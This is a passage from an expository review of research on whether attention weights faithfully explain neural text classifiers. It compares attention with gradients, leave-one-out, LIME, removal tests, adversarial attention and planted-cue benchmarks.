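The gradient in the table is the derivative of the predicted class's probability with respect to the attention weight. It measures how much the probability would rise if this hidden state got a little more weight. In the linear two-class case, the derivative of z with respect to α_i is the support s_i, and multiplying it by the weight gives the contribution α_i s_i. It therefore makes sense that the product flipped more decisions than the weight or the gradient alone.

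Next, Serrano and Smith removed hidden states one after another, starting from the top of a ranking, until the model's decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention usually needed fewer than a random order, but ranking by gradient did better. In all 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. Ranking by the product of the two often needed slightly fewer removals than ranking by gradient alone.

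Part of the explanation is that a hidden state with a large weight may support a class other than the predicted one, in which case removing it makes the decision firmer. The experiment also suits gradients because it changes the weights, and gradients estimate the effect of such changes. Serrano and Smith used the gradient ranking to show that there were smaller sets of decisive hidden states than those found by ranking attention weights, not as a gold standard.

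In the recurrent classifiers with attention over words, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large share of the tokens before the decision flipped, whichever ranking they used. A heatmap with three dark words does not show this. They suspected that the recurrent encoder had copied the evidence from a few words into the hidden states of many others, so they tested a convolutional encoder, which combines only nearby words. Decisions then flipped after far fewer removals. Without any encoder, the share they had to remove fell further, and attention ranked the tokens about as well as gradients did, or better.

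In this comparison, much of the trouble came from the encoder. In networks where each vector belonged to one word, attention was a fairly good guide to what the decision depended on, although the product was still better in many cases. These networks were also less accurate, by about 3 to 6 percentage points for the versions with attention over words.

### "Existence does not entail exclusivity"

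Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied to Jain and Wallace with two arguments. One is that a trained part of the network computes the attention weights from the hidden states, and the other parts learned to work with it. Jain and Wallace bypassed this part and chose new weights for each text separately. An IMDb review has 179 tokens on average, and the new weights only have to preserve a single output number, so it is not surprising that Jain and Wallace could find them. Wiegreffe and Pinter wanted to see a trained model produce such weights itself.

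Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", so the existence of a different one doesn't make it false. How convincing this is depends on what the user wants. If a plausible explanation is enough, several can be acceptable at once. If the explanation must be faithful, Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves consider the requirement that it be the only one well defined. They concede that if one model can produce very different weights for the same prediction, attention doesn't show how the model gets from input to output.

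The shuffling experiments are still informative despite the argument from training. Shuffling the weights while keeping the hidden states fixed tests how much the output layer of that particular network depended on them. If nearly all shuffles barely change the output, the weights had little influence on it, regardless of how they were trained. But the argument does weaken the evidence from the search for extreme alternatives, because that search may have found weights that no trained network would compute.

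### Equal weights and different random starts

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on Jain and Wallace's tasks with two labels. In the simplest test, they checked whether a task needs attention at all by training the same BiLSTM with all attention weights fixed at equal values and comparing its F1 with that of the normal version.

| Task | Learned attention | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
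| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Attention adds almost nothing on the two news tasks, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped them as unsuitable for the debate, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They kept SST as a borderline case.

However, this test shows whether the task requires attention, and a network that has learned to use attention may depend on it even when the task doesn't require it. For IMDb, training with equal weights lowered performance by 2.3 points, whereas Tutek and Šnajder's network lost 10.0 points when they imposed equal weights after training. The losses were 3.9 and 21.6 points for anemia, and 0.8 and 9.8 points for 20 Newsgroups, one of the tasks that Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped. The two teams trained their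 networks separately, but differences this large suggest that a good result from training with equal weights doesn't show that the normal network ignores its attention.

The next test measures how much attention weights vary between models that differ only in their seed, the value that determines the random numbers training starts from. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight such models and compared their attention weights on the same texts. If changing the seed changes the weights a lot, a large JSD in an adversarial search means less.

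On SST, the weights were surprisingly stable from seed to seed, so very different weights there would be unusual. In the records of patients without diabetes, the weights already varied a great deal between seeds, so the high JSD that Jain and Wallace found for this group is weaker evidence against attention. But a doctor reading the heatmap still has reason for caution, because which words stand out in such a record depends partly on the random numbers at the start of training.

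### Lending the weights to a simpler network

For their third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter built a network that processes each token without any information about its neighbours. It pools the results using weights supplied from outside, in both training and testing. If the weights from a BiLSTM point to useful words, they should help this simpler network as well. The table shows the network's F1 with four kinds of weights. The adversarial weights come from networks trained to attend to different tokens than the original BiLSTM does.

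| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better on every task with attention weights taken from the original BiLSTM than with equal weights. It also did better with the BiLSTM's attention weights than with those it learned in its own training. The gain is tiny on SST, but on the diabetes task F1 nearly doubles compared with equal weights. The simple network with the BiLSTM's attention weights also outperformed a full BiLSTM with equal weights.

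Adversarial weights were mostly poor guides, and on SST and IMDb they did much worse than equal weights. The exception was Anemia, where they scored 0.932, against 0.931 for the original weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest this is because most Anemia records have the positive label and tend to contain a few telling words that are hard to replace, and because the adversarial weights were closer to the original ones than on the other tasks.

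The test shows that ordinary attention weights are not arbitrary, because they contain information that another network can use. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness. In the *Moonport* example, the BiLSTM's weights would help the simple network, since "awful" is a good sign of a negative review, so the heatmap would pass the test even though it hides the title.

The reverse can also happen. If a BiLSTM gathers its evidence in the hidden state at the full stop, a high weight there correctly shows which state the model used. But a network given only the full stop itself would learn nothing, and the heatmap would fail because it highlights no informative words.

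Borrowed weights could also reveal the label. For example, a BiLSTM might put all its attention on a full stop in positive reviews and on a comma in negative ones. The simple network could then learn that a full stop means "positive" and classify the reviews very well, although neither punctuation mark is evidence of sentiment. There is no sign that this happened here, but a good score alone cannot rule it out.

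### Training an adversary

The adversarial weights come from Wiegreffe and Pinter's fourth test, the direct answer to their own complaint about the search for each text. They trained a complete BiLSTM to make nearly the same predictions as an existing one while attending to different tokens. For each text, the loss is

L = TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

Here ŷ_a and ŷ_b are the predictions of the adversary and the original network, α_a and α_b are their attention weights, and KL (Kullback-Leibler divergence) is another measure of how much two distributions differ. A larger λ rewards the adversary more for attention weights that differ from the original network's. One set of parameters has to work for the entire training set, and the adversary's own attention component has to compute the weights.

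For each task, the table shows the adversary with the highest F1 among those whose average JSD from the original weights was above 0.4.

| Task | Original F1 | Adversary F1 | TVD of predictions | JSD of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

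None of the four adversaries lost more than 0.8 points of F1. On IMDb, Wiegreffe and Pinter could raise the JSD to 0.615 and still get an F1 of 0.905. At a JSD of 0.691, almost the maximum, F1 was 0.888, which is still higher than that of the network with equal weights. On the diabetes task, the weights could change less without lowering F1 as much. An adversary with a JSD of 0.646 had an F1 of only 0.690, below that of the network with equal weights.

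Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that Jain and Wallace's search, run separately on each text, had considerably exaggerated how easy it is to manipulate attention. For a similar change in predictions, the search found weights much further from the original than the trained adversary did. In an IMDb review that praises "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", for example, the search put all the attention on a single token, while the adversary gave several tokens more than 0.1 each.

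They also acknowledged that most of their results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. Jain and Wallace exaggerated the extent of the problem, but the adversaries confirm their basic suspicion. A trained component computes the adversaries' weights, as the condition requires, and the adversaries are about as accurate as the original models. High accuracy therefore gives no assurance that the attention is on any particular words.

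The IMDb adversary from the guide test is an extreme case of this. It had an F1 of 0.905 on its own, but its weights lowered the simple network's F1 to 0.700. It attended largely to words that are little use by themselves, yet it still classified most reviews correctly. Either its encoder had carried evidence from other words to those positions, or the small weights left on informative words were enough.

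The adversaries are different networks from the original, with different hidden states, and two networks can make the same prediction in different ways. The adversaries therefore do not show that the original network's weights misrepresent how it works. To learn what one network relied on, researchers have to intervene in that network, as Jain and Wallace and Serrano and Smith did.

### The cost of imitation

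Tutek and Šnajder repeated the experiment with trained adversaries but found it hard to draw conclusions from it. They mainly object that the adversary learns to copy the original network's outputs instead of the correct labels, so it has to make the same mistakes. They believe this pushes the adversary towards the same patterns in the data and therefore towards similar attention.

One of their examples shows why this is plausible. The sentence recommends a film to people who like "difficult" films, and all their classifiers labeled it negative because of that word. Training a network to reproduce this mistake would push it strongly to rely on "difficult" as well.

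Some of Wiegreffe and Pinter's figures are consistent with the objection. When they set λ to 0, so that the adversary only had to imitate the original model's predictions, its attention stayed close to the original's, with an average JSD between 0.043 on IMDb and 0.098 on the diabetes task. This could also be because networks of the same design tend to learn similar weights, as the stable results across seeds on SST suggest. But if Tutek and Šnajder are right, the attention of two equally accurate networks can differ more than the trained adversaries show.

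Dropping the requirement that the adversary match the original model's predictions would change the question, however. Jain and Wallace's argument was about different explanations for the same prediction, and an adversary that makes other predictions can't provide them. Training the adversary on the correct labels would instead show how much attention varies among good classifiers, which is also useful to know.

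Tutek and Šnajder also object that a high JSD doesn't show whether the adversary has moved the attention from one good piece of evidence to another or from evidence to irrelevant words. Telling these apart requires labels for which words count as evidence in each text, and most of the datasets in this debate lack them.

### Attention and informative hidden states

In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) used a different method to study Serrano and Smith's narrower question of whether the hidden states with the most attention also contain the most information about the output. They measured mutual information, which is high if knowing one quantity makes another easier to predict.

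They ranked the hidden states of each text by attention and grouped states of the same rank across the test set. Because mutual information is hard to compute for vectors, they clustered the states in each group and measured how well a state's cluster predicted the network's output. They then computed a rank correlation between attention and mutual information, with more weight on the top ranks. A value of 1 means that higher attention always went with more information.

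The correlation depended strongly on the type of attention. The usual form, which computes scores as v · tanh(W h + b), had an average correlation of 0.80 across encoders and tasks, and 0.92 when the encoder was a BiLSTM. A simpler form that scores hidden states without the tanh step reached only 0.45.

To find out which part of the network was responsible, Wen and colleagues also froze the hidden states and retrained only the attention component. The correlation did not fall. When they froze the attention weights and retrained everything else, it fell on all tasks, by 0.16 on IMDb and by 1.32 on 20 Newsgroups. Attention evidently learns to find informative hidden states, and the encoder does not reliably move information to the positions with high attention weights.

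They then trained adversaries with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method. On AG News, the adversary's accuracy was 0.96, the same as the original model's, but the JSD between the two models' attention weights was 0.664, close to the maximum. Even so, the correlation between attention and information was only 0.05 lower in the adversary. On the other six classification tasks, it fell by at most 0.09.

Wen and colleagues take this as evidence that attention is robust to manipulation. It also suggests how both sides of the 2019 dispute can be partly right. Two networks can make nearly the same predictions with attention on almost entirely different tokens, yet in each network the positions with the most attention tend to hold the most information about its output. A heatmap may therefore show fairly well where a network has gathered its evidence without reliably showing which words that evidence came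 from. Wen and colleagues say the main gap in their analysis is tracing hidden states back to the input.

Their result is also weak evidence about any single heatmap, because they computed the information for each rank over a whole test set. And a hidden state can contain information that the output layer doesn't use.

The correlation was weaker in models whose attention weights were nearly equal. When Wen and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that tends to produce more uneven weights, the correlation rose or stayed the same in 85 of 99 combinations of model and dataset. Therefore, when most words in a heatmap have a similar shade, ranking them by shade is an unreliable guide even to the hidden states.

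## Experiments that remove words, and comparison with other importance scores

Changing the attention weights but not the text shows how much the output depends on particular hidden states. A heatmap shades words, but the encoder may have moved a word's information to another position before attention is applied. To test the words themselves, researchers have compared attention weights with scores that relate each word directly to the output, and have deleted the shaded words and rerun the classifier.

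### Correlation with gradients and leave-one-out

Jain and Wallace made the first kind of comparison alongside their shuffling experiments. They ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient and by leave-one-out, and measured how well the rankings matched with Kendall's tau. To compute tau, one takes every pair of words and checks whether both rankings put the same word first:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

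Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones −1.

In the earlier text with tokens A, B and C, whose attention weights were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, agreement with attention depends heavily on the importance score used for comparison. Deleting A changes z by 0.69, deleting B by 0.62 and deleting C by 0.17, so leave-one-out gives the same ranking as attention and τ is 1. Ranking the tokens by the size of their contributions (0.06, 0.60 and 0.10) gives the order B, C, A. Only the relative order of B and C then matches attention, so τ is −0.33.

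Jain and Wallace compared a BiLSTM with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately. The table gives the average τ for each task's two classes.

| Task | Gradients, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradients, no mixing of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.37 and 0.37 | 0.30 and 0.31 | 0.65 and 0.66 |
| SST | 0.40 and 0.38 | 0.34 and 0.33 | 0.69 and 0.69 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08 and 0.13 | 0.05 and 0.14 | 0.65 and 0.66 |
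| AG News | 0.42 and 0.35 | 0.35 and 0.32 | 0.77 and 0.75 |
| Anemia | 0.42 and 0.43 | 0.42 and 0.44 | 0.81 and 0.81 |

A τ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients agree on the order of about 68% of word pairs, while unrelated rankings would agree on half. On 20 Newsgroups they agree on about 55%. Without mixing, agreement rises to more than 80% on every task in the table.

Jain and Wallace's gradient score is the size of the derivative of the output with respect to a word's presence, computed with the attention weights held fixed. They wanted to know how the output would respond if a word changed slightly but still received the attention shown in the heatmap. The score therefore leaves out any effect a word has by changing the weights. Leave-one-out includes that effect and gave similar results.

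Holding attention fixed also helps explain the last column. In the encoder without mixing, the gradient score is nearly proportional to the size of the word's contribution, |α_i s_i|. The score contains the attention weight, as in Lopardo and colleagues' one-layer transformer, so a high correlation with attention is expected. In a BiLSTM, a word's gradient score also includes its effects on the hidden states at other positions, each multiplied by the attention weight there. A word with little attention can therefore have a high score because its neighbour has a lot. This fits Jain and Wallace's explanation that the encoder mixes information between words.

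The low values could result from how τ is calculated. It gives every pair of words the same weight, and most pairs consist of two words that hardly matter. The hospital records in the anemia task average 2,188 tokens, or about 2.4 million pairs, and fewer than 1% of those pairs include one of the ten most important words. Two methods could agree perfectly about those ten words and still have a low τ. Jain and Wallace reply that this noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, yet those two agreed with each other more than either did with attention, by 0.2 or more on average. The reply is reasonable, but they concede that attention might still agree well with the other scores about the top few words.

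Tau is also a poor guide to whether a classifier uses its attention weights. When Tutek and Šnajder shuffled the weights, F1 fell by 22 points for the anemia classifier and only 4 for the AG News classifier, but the correlations for the two tasks are similar. The lowest correlations are on 20 Newsgroups, where shuffling lowered F1 by 14 points. The two teams trained their networks separately, so the comparison is rough.

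### What agreement can prove

Even a perfect correlation with gradient or leave-one-out scores wouldn't show that attention weights are right, because nobody has established that those scores are right. Jain and Wallace say that they don't regard them as ground truth, and that how strong the correlation should be is subjective.

Leave-one-out and gradient scores can agree with each other and both miss the evidence. Leave-one-out removes one word at a time, so it overlooks two hedges if either is enough for the label. If the classifier is almost certain of the label, the gradients are also near zero, because a small change hardly moves a probability that is already close to 1. If attention highlights both hedges in this case, it is the most useful of the three methods, even though it disagrees with the other two.

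There is also no single gradient score to compare attention weights with. A gradient has an entry for every dimension of a word's vector, and a developer has to reduce these to one number. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, tried both the average of the entries and the length of the vector they form. They rated each method on five properties, including faithfulness and agreement with human marks, and scaled the mean rating to between 0 and 1. For BERT on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the gradient multiplied by the input scored 0.796 with the length and 0.364 with the average. They suspect that averaging smooths out the differences between words. Disagreement with the averaged version is therefore weak evidence against an attention weight.

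Correlation studies are still useful as a warning. If two methods rank the words of the same text very differently, at least one of them is a poor answer to the user's question, but we can't tell which without stating that question.

### The argument for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova think most of this literature has a clear goal, which is to find the input words that mattered most for a prediction. They argue that a developer with this goal has no good reason to use attention. Input saliency methods, such as gradients, normally follow the whole computation from the words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one step in the middle. They find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients directly.

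Convenience is also a weak argument for attention. Attention weights are available as soon as the classifier has made its prediction. A gradient also needs a backward pass through the network, the same calculation used in training, but Bastings and Filippova point out that this takes one line of code. Leave-one-out takes more computation because it runs the classifier once for each word and once for the whole text.

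They do not recommend a particular saliency method, but they distinguish sensitivity from a word's actual effect on the prediction. A plain gradient measures sensitivity, while multiplying the gradient by the word's vector estimates the effect. A third method, integrated gradients, compensates for gradients that vanish when the classifier is confident. It moves from a blank input to the real text in small steps, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in each word's vector.

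Bastings and Filippova still consider attention worth studying for other purposes. Researchers who want to know what a transformer's attention heads do have to look at the attention weights. They also note that attention can help people who don't need a faithful explanation, and cite a 2019 experiment by Strout and colleagues in which people completed a task faster with highlighting from attention trained on human marks than with random highlighting or ordinary attention. The writing tutor is also a use that doesn't require a faithful explanation.

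Their argument shows that saliency methods are designed to measure the right thing, but not that any given method measures it accurately, and they acknowledge that some have proved unreliable. They also consider a list of word scores an explanation only in a very narrow sense. Such a list can't show, for example, that "good" counted against a film because "not" came before it.

### Removing the highlighted words

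A more direct test deletes the words a method has picked out and observes the model. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets with human-marked evidence, defined two measures that many later studies use. Let p(x) be the probability the model gives to its original prediction for the text x, and let r be the selected words. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

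sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Removing the words a prediction depends on should lower its probability, so a good selection has high comprehensiveness. The selected words alone should produce nearly the same prediction, so a good selection has low sufficiency, despite the name.

The toy classifier gave "Aspirin may reduce swelling" a probability of 0.91 of expressing uncertainty. Suppose that deleting words doesn't change the hidden states and scores of the others. The probability is then 0.30 without "may" and 0.95 with "may" alone, so the word's comprehensiveness is 0.61 and its sufficiency is −0.04, both excellent. For "swelling", the figures are −0.01 and 0.79. Removing the word raises the probability slightly, to 0.92, and keeping only that word lowers it to 0.12, so the classifier would label the word alone as expressing no uncertainty.

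Attention weights and gradients are scores, so researchers have to decide how many top words to select. DeYoung and colleagues removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and averaged the results. For five datasets, they used a BERT encoder followed by a BiLSTM with attention pooling. The table gives the average comprehensiveness of each score.

| Task | Random | Attention | Gradient | LIME |
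|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.058 | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 |
| Checking a claim against a source (FEVER) | 0.034 | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 |
| Common-sense questions (CoS-E) | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (e-SNLI) | 0.081 | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 |

Attention came last of the three methods on all seven tasks, including the two with longer texts, for which DeYoung and colleagues used a simpler encoder. On the claim-checking task, removing the words with the most attention hurt the prediction barely more than removing random words did, even though the model was reasonably good at the task, with an F1 of 0.87.

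Attention did somewhat better on sufficiency. It scored better than the gradient on five of the seven datasets, but worse than LIME on all seven. On e-SNLI, the words with the most attention supported the prediction less well than random words, with scores of 0.583 and 0.487 respectively (lower is better).

The methods ranked differently when scored on agreement with human marks. Attention did better than both gradients and LIME on five of the seven datasets, so a reader would often have preferred the explanation that did worst on comprehensiveness.

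LIME has an advantage in this test because it is fitted to the effects of deleting words, so it should predict them well. That is a good reason to use LIME to predict those effects, but it makes LIME's lead weaker evidence of faithfulness in general.

Atanasova and colleagues reached a different ranking with a similar test. They left attention out and compared six other methods on three tasks and three kinds of network. They masked from 0% to 100% of the words in steps of 10%, starting with the highest-scoring words, and recorded how quickly the model's performance dropped. Gradient-based methods were the most faithful by this measure, ahead of LIME. The two studies used different networks, tasks and ways of measuring the drop, so their disagreement doesn't show that either is wrong. But because the rankings differ, the evidence for any particular replacement for attention is weaker than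 the evidence that better methods exist.

### Texts with holes

The main objection to all these tests is that the output may change merely because a text with missing words is unlike the training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, note that evaluations typically delete words or replace them with a fixed value. They argue that the altered texts should be similar to the training data because explanations should be socially aligned, which roughly means that an explanation should mean what people take it to mean. A user takes a high score to mean that the word mattered, and would not expect it to reflect the effect of an unusual input on the model.

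Deleting a word can also create new evidence. Suppose the writing tutor's classifier correctly finds no error in a sentence. Deleting "the" may introduce a typical learner's mistake. If the classifier then correctly detects an error, leave-one-out gives "the" a high score.

Even when every method removes the same number of tokens, some removals disrupt a sentence more than others. A sentence without its verb is stranger than one without its commas, so a method that favours verbs can look more faithful than it is. The random baseline shows how much damage removal does by itself, but only for randomly chosen tokens.

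With large language models, the test can also fail in the opposite way. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) asked open models from 2023 and 2024 to classify texts, masked the words that each of several methods ranked as most important, and counted how often the predicted label changed. On e-SNLI, masking every word of the text changed none of Mistral 7B's or Llama 2 7B's labels. Before further training, these models did little better than chance on the task, and Llama 2 answered "entailment" for more than 80% of the examples. If a model gives the same answer regardless of the text, masking won't have much effect whichever words are chosen, so the test can't be used to judge the explanations.

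Fayyaz and colleagues then trained the models on the tasks, which made the results more informative. For Llama 3 8B after this training, the table shows the percentage of labels that changed when words were masked. In each text, every method except the last masked the same number of words as people had marked.

| Words masked | e-SNLI | FEVER | Medical biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 28.3 | 8.7 | 0.9 |
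| Highest attention | 29.7 | 11.3 | 10.7 |
| Highest gradient | 45.0 | 12.3 | 15.2 |
| Highest gradient × input | 46.0 | 14.0 | 18.8 |
| Marked by people | 51.0 | 18.0 | 22.3 |
| All | 81.3 | 29.7 | 73.2 |

Masking by gradient changed more labels than masking by attention, both here and for the other two models on all three tasks. The gap was wide on e-SNLI, where masking by attention changed almost the same number of labels as masking words at random, but it was only one point on FEVER. With about 300 test examples, one point is about three examples.

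The last column shows results for recognising a person's medical occupation from a biography. Masking everything changed 73% of the labels, but no selection of words changed more than 23%, because the rest of the biography still contained enough evidence. This redundancy was less pronounced before training, when masking the human-marked words changed 41% of Llama 3's labels. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the model learned further cues in training and could then do without the marked words. A low figure in such a test may therefore mean either that the explanation missed the evidence or that the model had more evidence than it needed.

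### Retraining and training with gaps

One remedy is ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), a benchmark that Hooker and colleagues published in 2019. It removes the highest-scoring part of every input, trains a new model on the altered data and measures how far accuracy drops. The new model is trained on inputs with missing parts, so the altered test inputs resemble its training data. DeYoung and colleagues describe their measures as similar in concept, except that they reuse the existing model instead of retraining for each share of removed words.

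That saves a lot of computing. Testing four methods at five levels of removal requires training 20 new models, or 100 if each training is repeated five times to average out chance.

The more serious drawback is that retraining tests a different model. Suppose every hedged sentence contains both "may" and "seems", and the original classifier uses only "may". An explanation that highlights "may" is faithful. But once the tester removes "may" everywhere, the retrained classifier learns to use "seems" and is as accurate as before, so the explanation fails the test. The tester could compute new scores with the retrained classifier, remove "seems" as well and train again. This would uncover the second hedge, but the result would then depend on the explanations of several classifiers. Retraining is better for finding out whether the removed words held information that the rest of the data lacks.

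Retraining can also err in the other direction, because the pattern of gaps left by the removed tokens may reveal the label, just as the pattern of borrowed attention weights could. The new classifier's accuracy then stays high, and the tester wrongly concludes that the removed tokens contained little information.

Another remedy is to train the classifier on masked texts, so that the tester can later remove words without retraining and study the same network that makes the predictions. Edin and colleagues trained their classifier for medical codes this way, although their purpose was to improve the explanations. But this doesn't help anyone who wants to check a classifier already in use, and the training may change which words the network relies on. If "may" is often masked, for example, the network could learn to use "seems" as well. Training with random gaps also doesn't guarantee that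 the network will work properly when words are removed systematically, according to an explanation.

Fayyaz and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Yin and colleagues in which different ways of disturbing the input led to significantly different sets of faithful words. The easiest precaution is to remove words in several ways and average the results, but averaging hides the disagreement without resolving it.

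None of these remedies has become standard. In *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, a survey whose current version covers papers up to 2025, Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022) judge that methods for evaluating explanations are not yet mature. The 2026 finding that faithfulness criteria rank explanations differently supports this judgment.

### Words that count against the verdict

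Most of the tests above ask how much a word matters and pay little attention to its direction. Because attention weights have no sign, a heatmap can shade a word that made the verdict less likely as darkly as one that supported it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, designed a test for this fault. It takes the token with the largest score, ignoring the sign, removes it and computes the change in the probability of the predicted label:

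ΔC = p(x) − p(x without the token)

If the score is positive, the probability should fall, and if it is negative, the probability should rise. Anything else counts as a violation.

In the text with tokens A, B and C, attention ranks A first with a weight of 0.6, but deleting A raises z from 0.56 to 1.25, which is a violation. Ranking by contribution puts B first with 0.60, and deleting B lowers z to −0.06, as it should. Liu and colleagues give a real example, a restaurant review that praises "good service" and complains of "horrible garbage". The prediction is negative, but the attention weights mark both phrases as if they supported it.

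They tested nine scoring methods on nine datasets, removing the token in three ways and averaging the results. For LSTM and convolutional networks with attention, and two similar networks that answer questions about pictures, the top attention weight failed in 31% of cases, the worst result apart from random scores, which failed in 43%. The best method multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to that weight, and failed in 7%. The same product also did best when Serrano and Smith removed single hidden states.

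Liu and colleagues attribute attention's poor result mainly to its lack of a sign. They checked this by adding parts of the gradient one at a time. The table shows violations in percent.

| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about pictures (VQA 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31 | 28 | 40 |
| Weight with the sign of the gradient | 16 | 18 | 27 |
| Weight times the size of the gradient | 15 | 7 | 25 |
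| Weight times the gradient | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The second row keeps the same top token and corrects only its sign. This removes between a third and half of the violations, which supports their explanation. But the scores in the third row, which have no sign either, do at least as well as those in the second. They improve on plain attention by choosing a different top token, whose removal more often lowers the probability. The missing sign therefore accounts for about half of the problem, and the rest comes from attention often ranking the wrong token first.

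The results were different for transformers, which Liu and colleagues tested only on questions about pictures. Attention weights from the last layer failed in 45% of cases, hardly better than random scores at 47%. Two methods that can produce negative scores did no better. The gradient multiplied by the input failed in 50% of cases, and a form of layer-wise relevance propagation failed in 46%. Evidently, a signed score doesn't help much if the sign is often wrong. A method that combines attention with its gradients across all the layers had the lowest failure rate, 21%. In a separate experiment with the simpler networks, adding layers increased violations for almost every method.

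One fair objection is that attention weights are meant to measure importance, not direction. This defends the weights, but not a display that presents the shaded words as the reason for a verdict. A better objection is that the test counts every violation equally, whether removing a word moves the probability from 0.970 to 0.971 or from 0.6 to 0.9. In a long text with much redundant evidence, removing one word may barely change the output, and the direction of that change may depend more on the gap left in the text than on the word itself.

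## Tests in which the right answer is known in advance

Removal tests are hard to interpret because nobody knows beforehand what the classifier relied on. Researchers can avoid this problem by putting the evidence into the training data themselves.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) built such a test from beer reviews in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They discarded the real ratings and labelled each review positive or negative at random. Then they changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. No other word helps to predict the label, so a classifier that ignores the articles can only guess. On 1,000 test reviews it would get about 500 right, and almost certainly fewer than 600. A classifier that gets 97% right must be using the articles, so an explanation that doesn't highlight them leaves out evidence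 the classifier used, regardless of which words people think matter.

Researchers can also randomize the labels only partly, keeping each one with probability r and flipping it otherwise. A classifier that ignores the planted cue then has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. With r = 0.7, that limit is 70%, so an accuracy of 95% shows that the classifier uses the cue, though it may also use the original evidence.

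Both classes need a cue. If only the positive reviews contained a special word, the classifier could label a review negative because the word is missing, and there would be no right word to highlight in that review. In the beer reviews, both classes have a cue in the same kind of place.

### How the type of cue changes the ranking

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues developed a protocol of this kind for comparing explanation methods. Sarpong and Commey consider it important because it provides a controlled standard for what a model relied on, which human marks alone cannot.

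Bastings and colleagues took three datasets and enlarged each by 20% with altered copies of its texts. Into these copies they inserted artificial tokens that determined the label, in one of three ways:

- Single token: one of two artificial tokens appears, and each stands for one label.
- Token in context: the same tokens determine the label, but only if a further artificial token is also in the text.
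- Ordered pair: both label tokens appear, and the one that comes first determines the label.

Cues made of several tokens also occur in real data. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier findings that BERT classifiers trained on IMDb largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating like "3 out of 10", where the "3" alone would not reveal the label.

They then checked that the classifiers had learned the cues. On new texts in which the cue set the label, every classifier was right at least 99.7% of the time. Classifiers of the same design trained only on the original data scored 50% on these texts, so the other words did not help predict the label.

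They compared gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, integrated gradients and LIME. They left out attention, which they considered a weak predictor, citing Bastings and Filippova. Their results still matter for attention, because researchers often judge attention weights by how well they agree with these other scores.

The table shows precision on IMDb, measured as the share of top-ranked tokens that are cue tokens. Only the top token counts for a single-token cue, and the top two count for the other cues.

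| Network and score | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, length of gradient | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| BiLSTM, gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| BiLSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| BiLSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| BERT, length of gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT, gradient × input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
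| BERT, LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

For the BiLSTM, all four methods find a single token perfectly, so a test with only this cue would not distinguish them. On the other two cues, gradient × input goes from last place to first. Gradient length works best for BERT on all three cues, but for the BiLSTM it finds only about one token of each pair.

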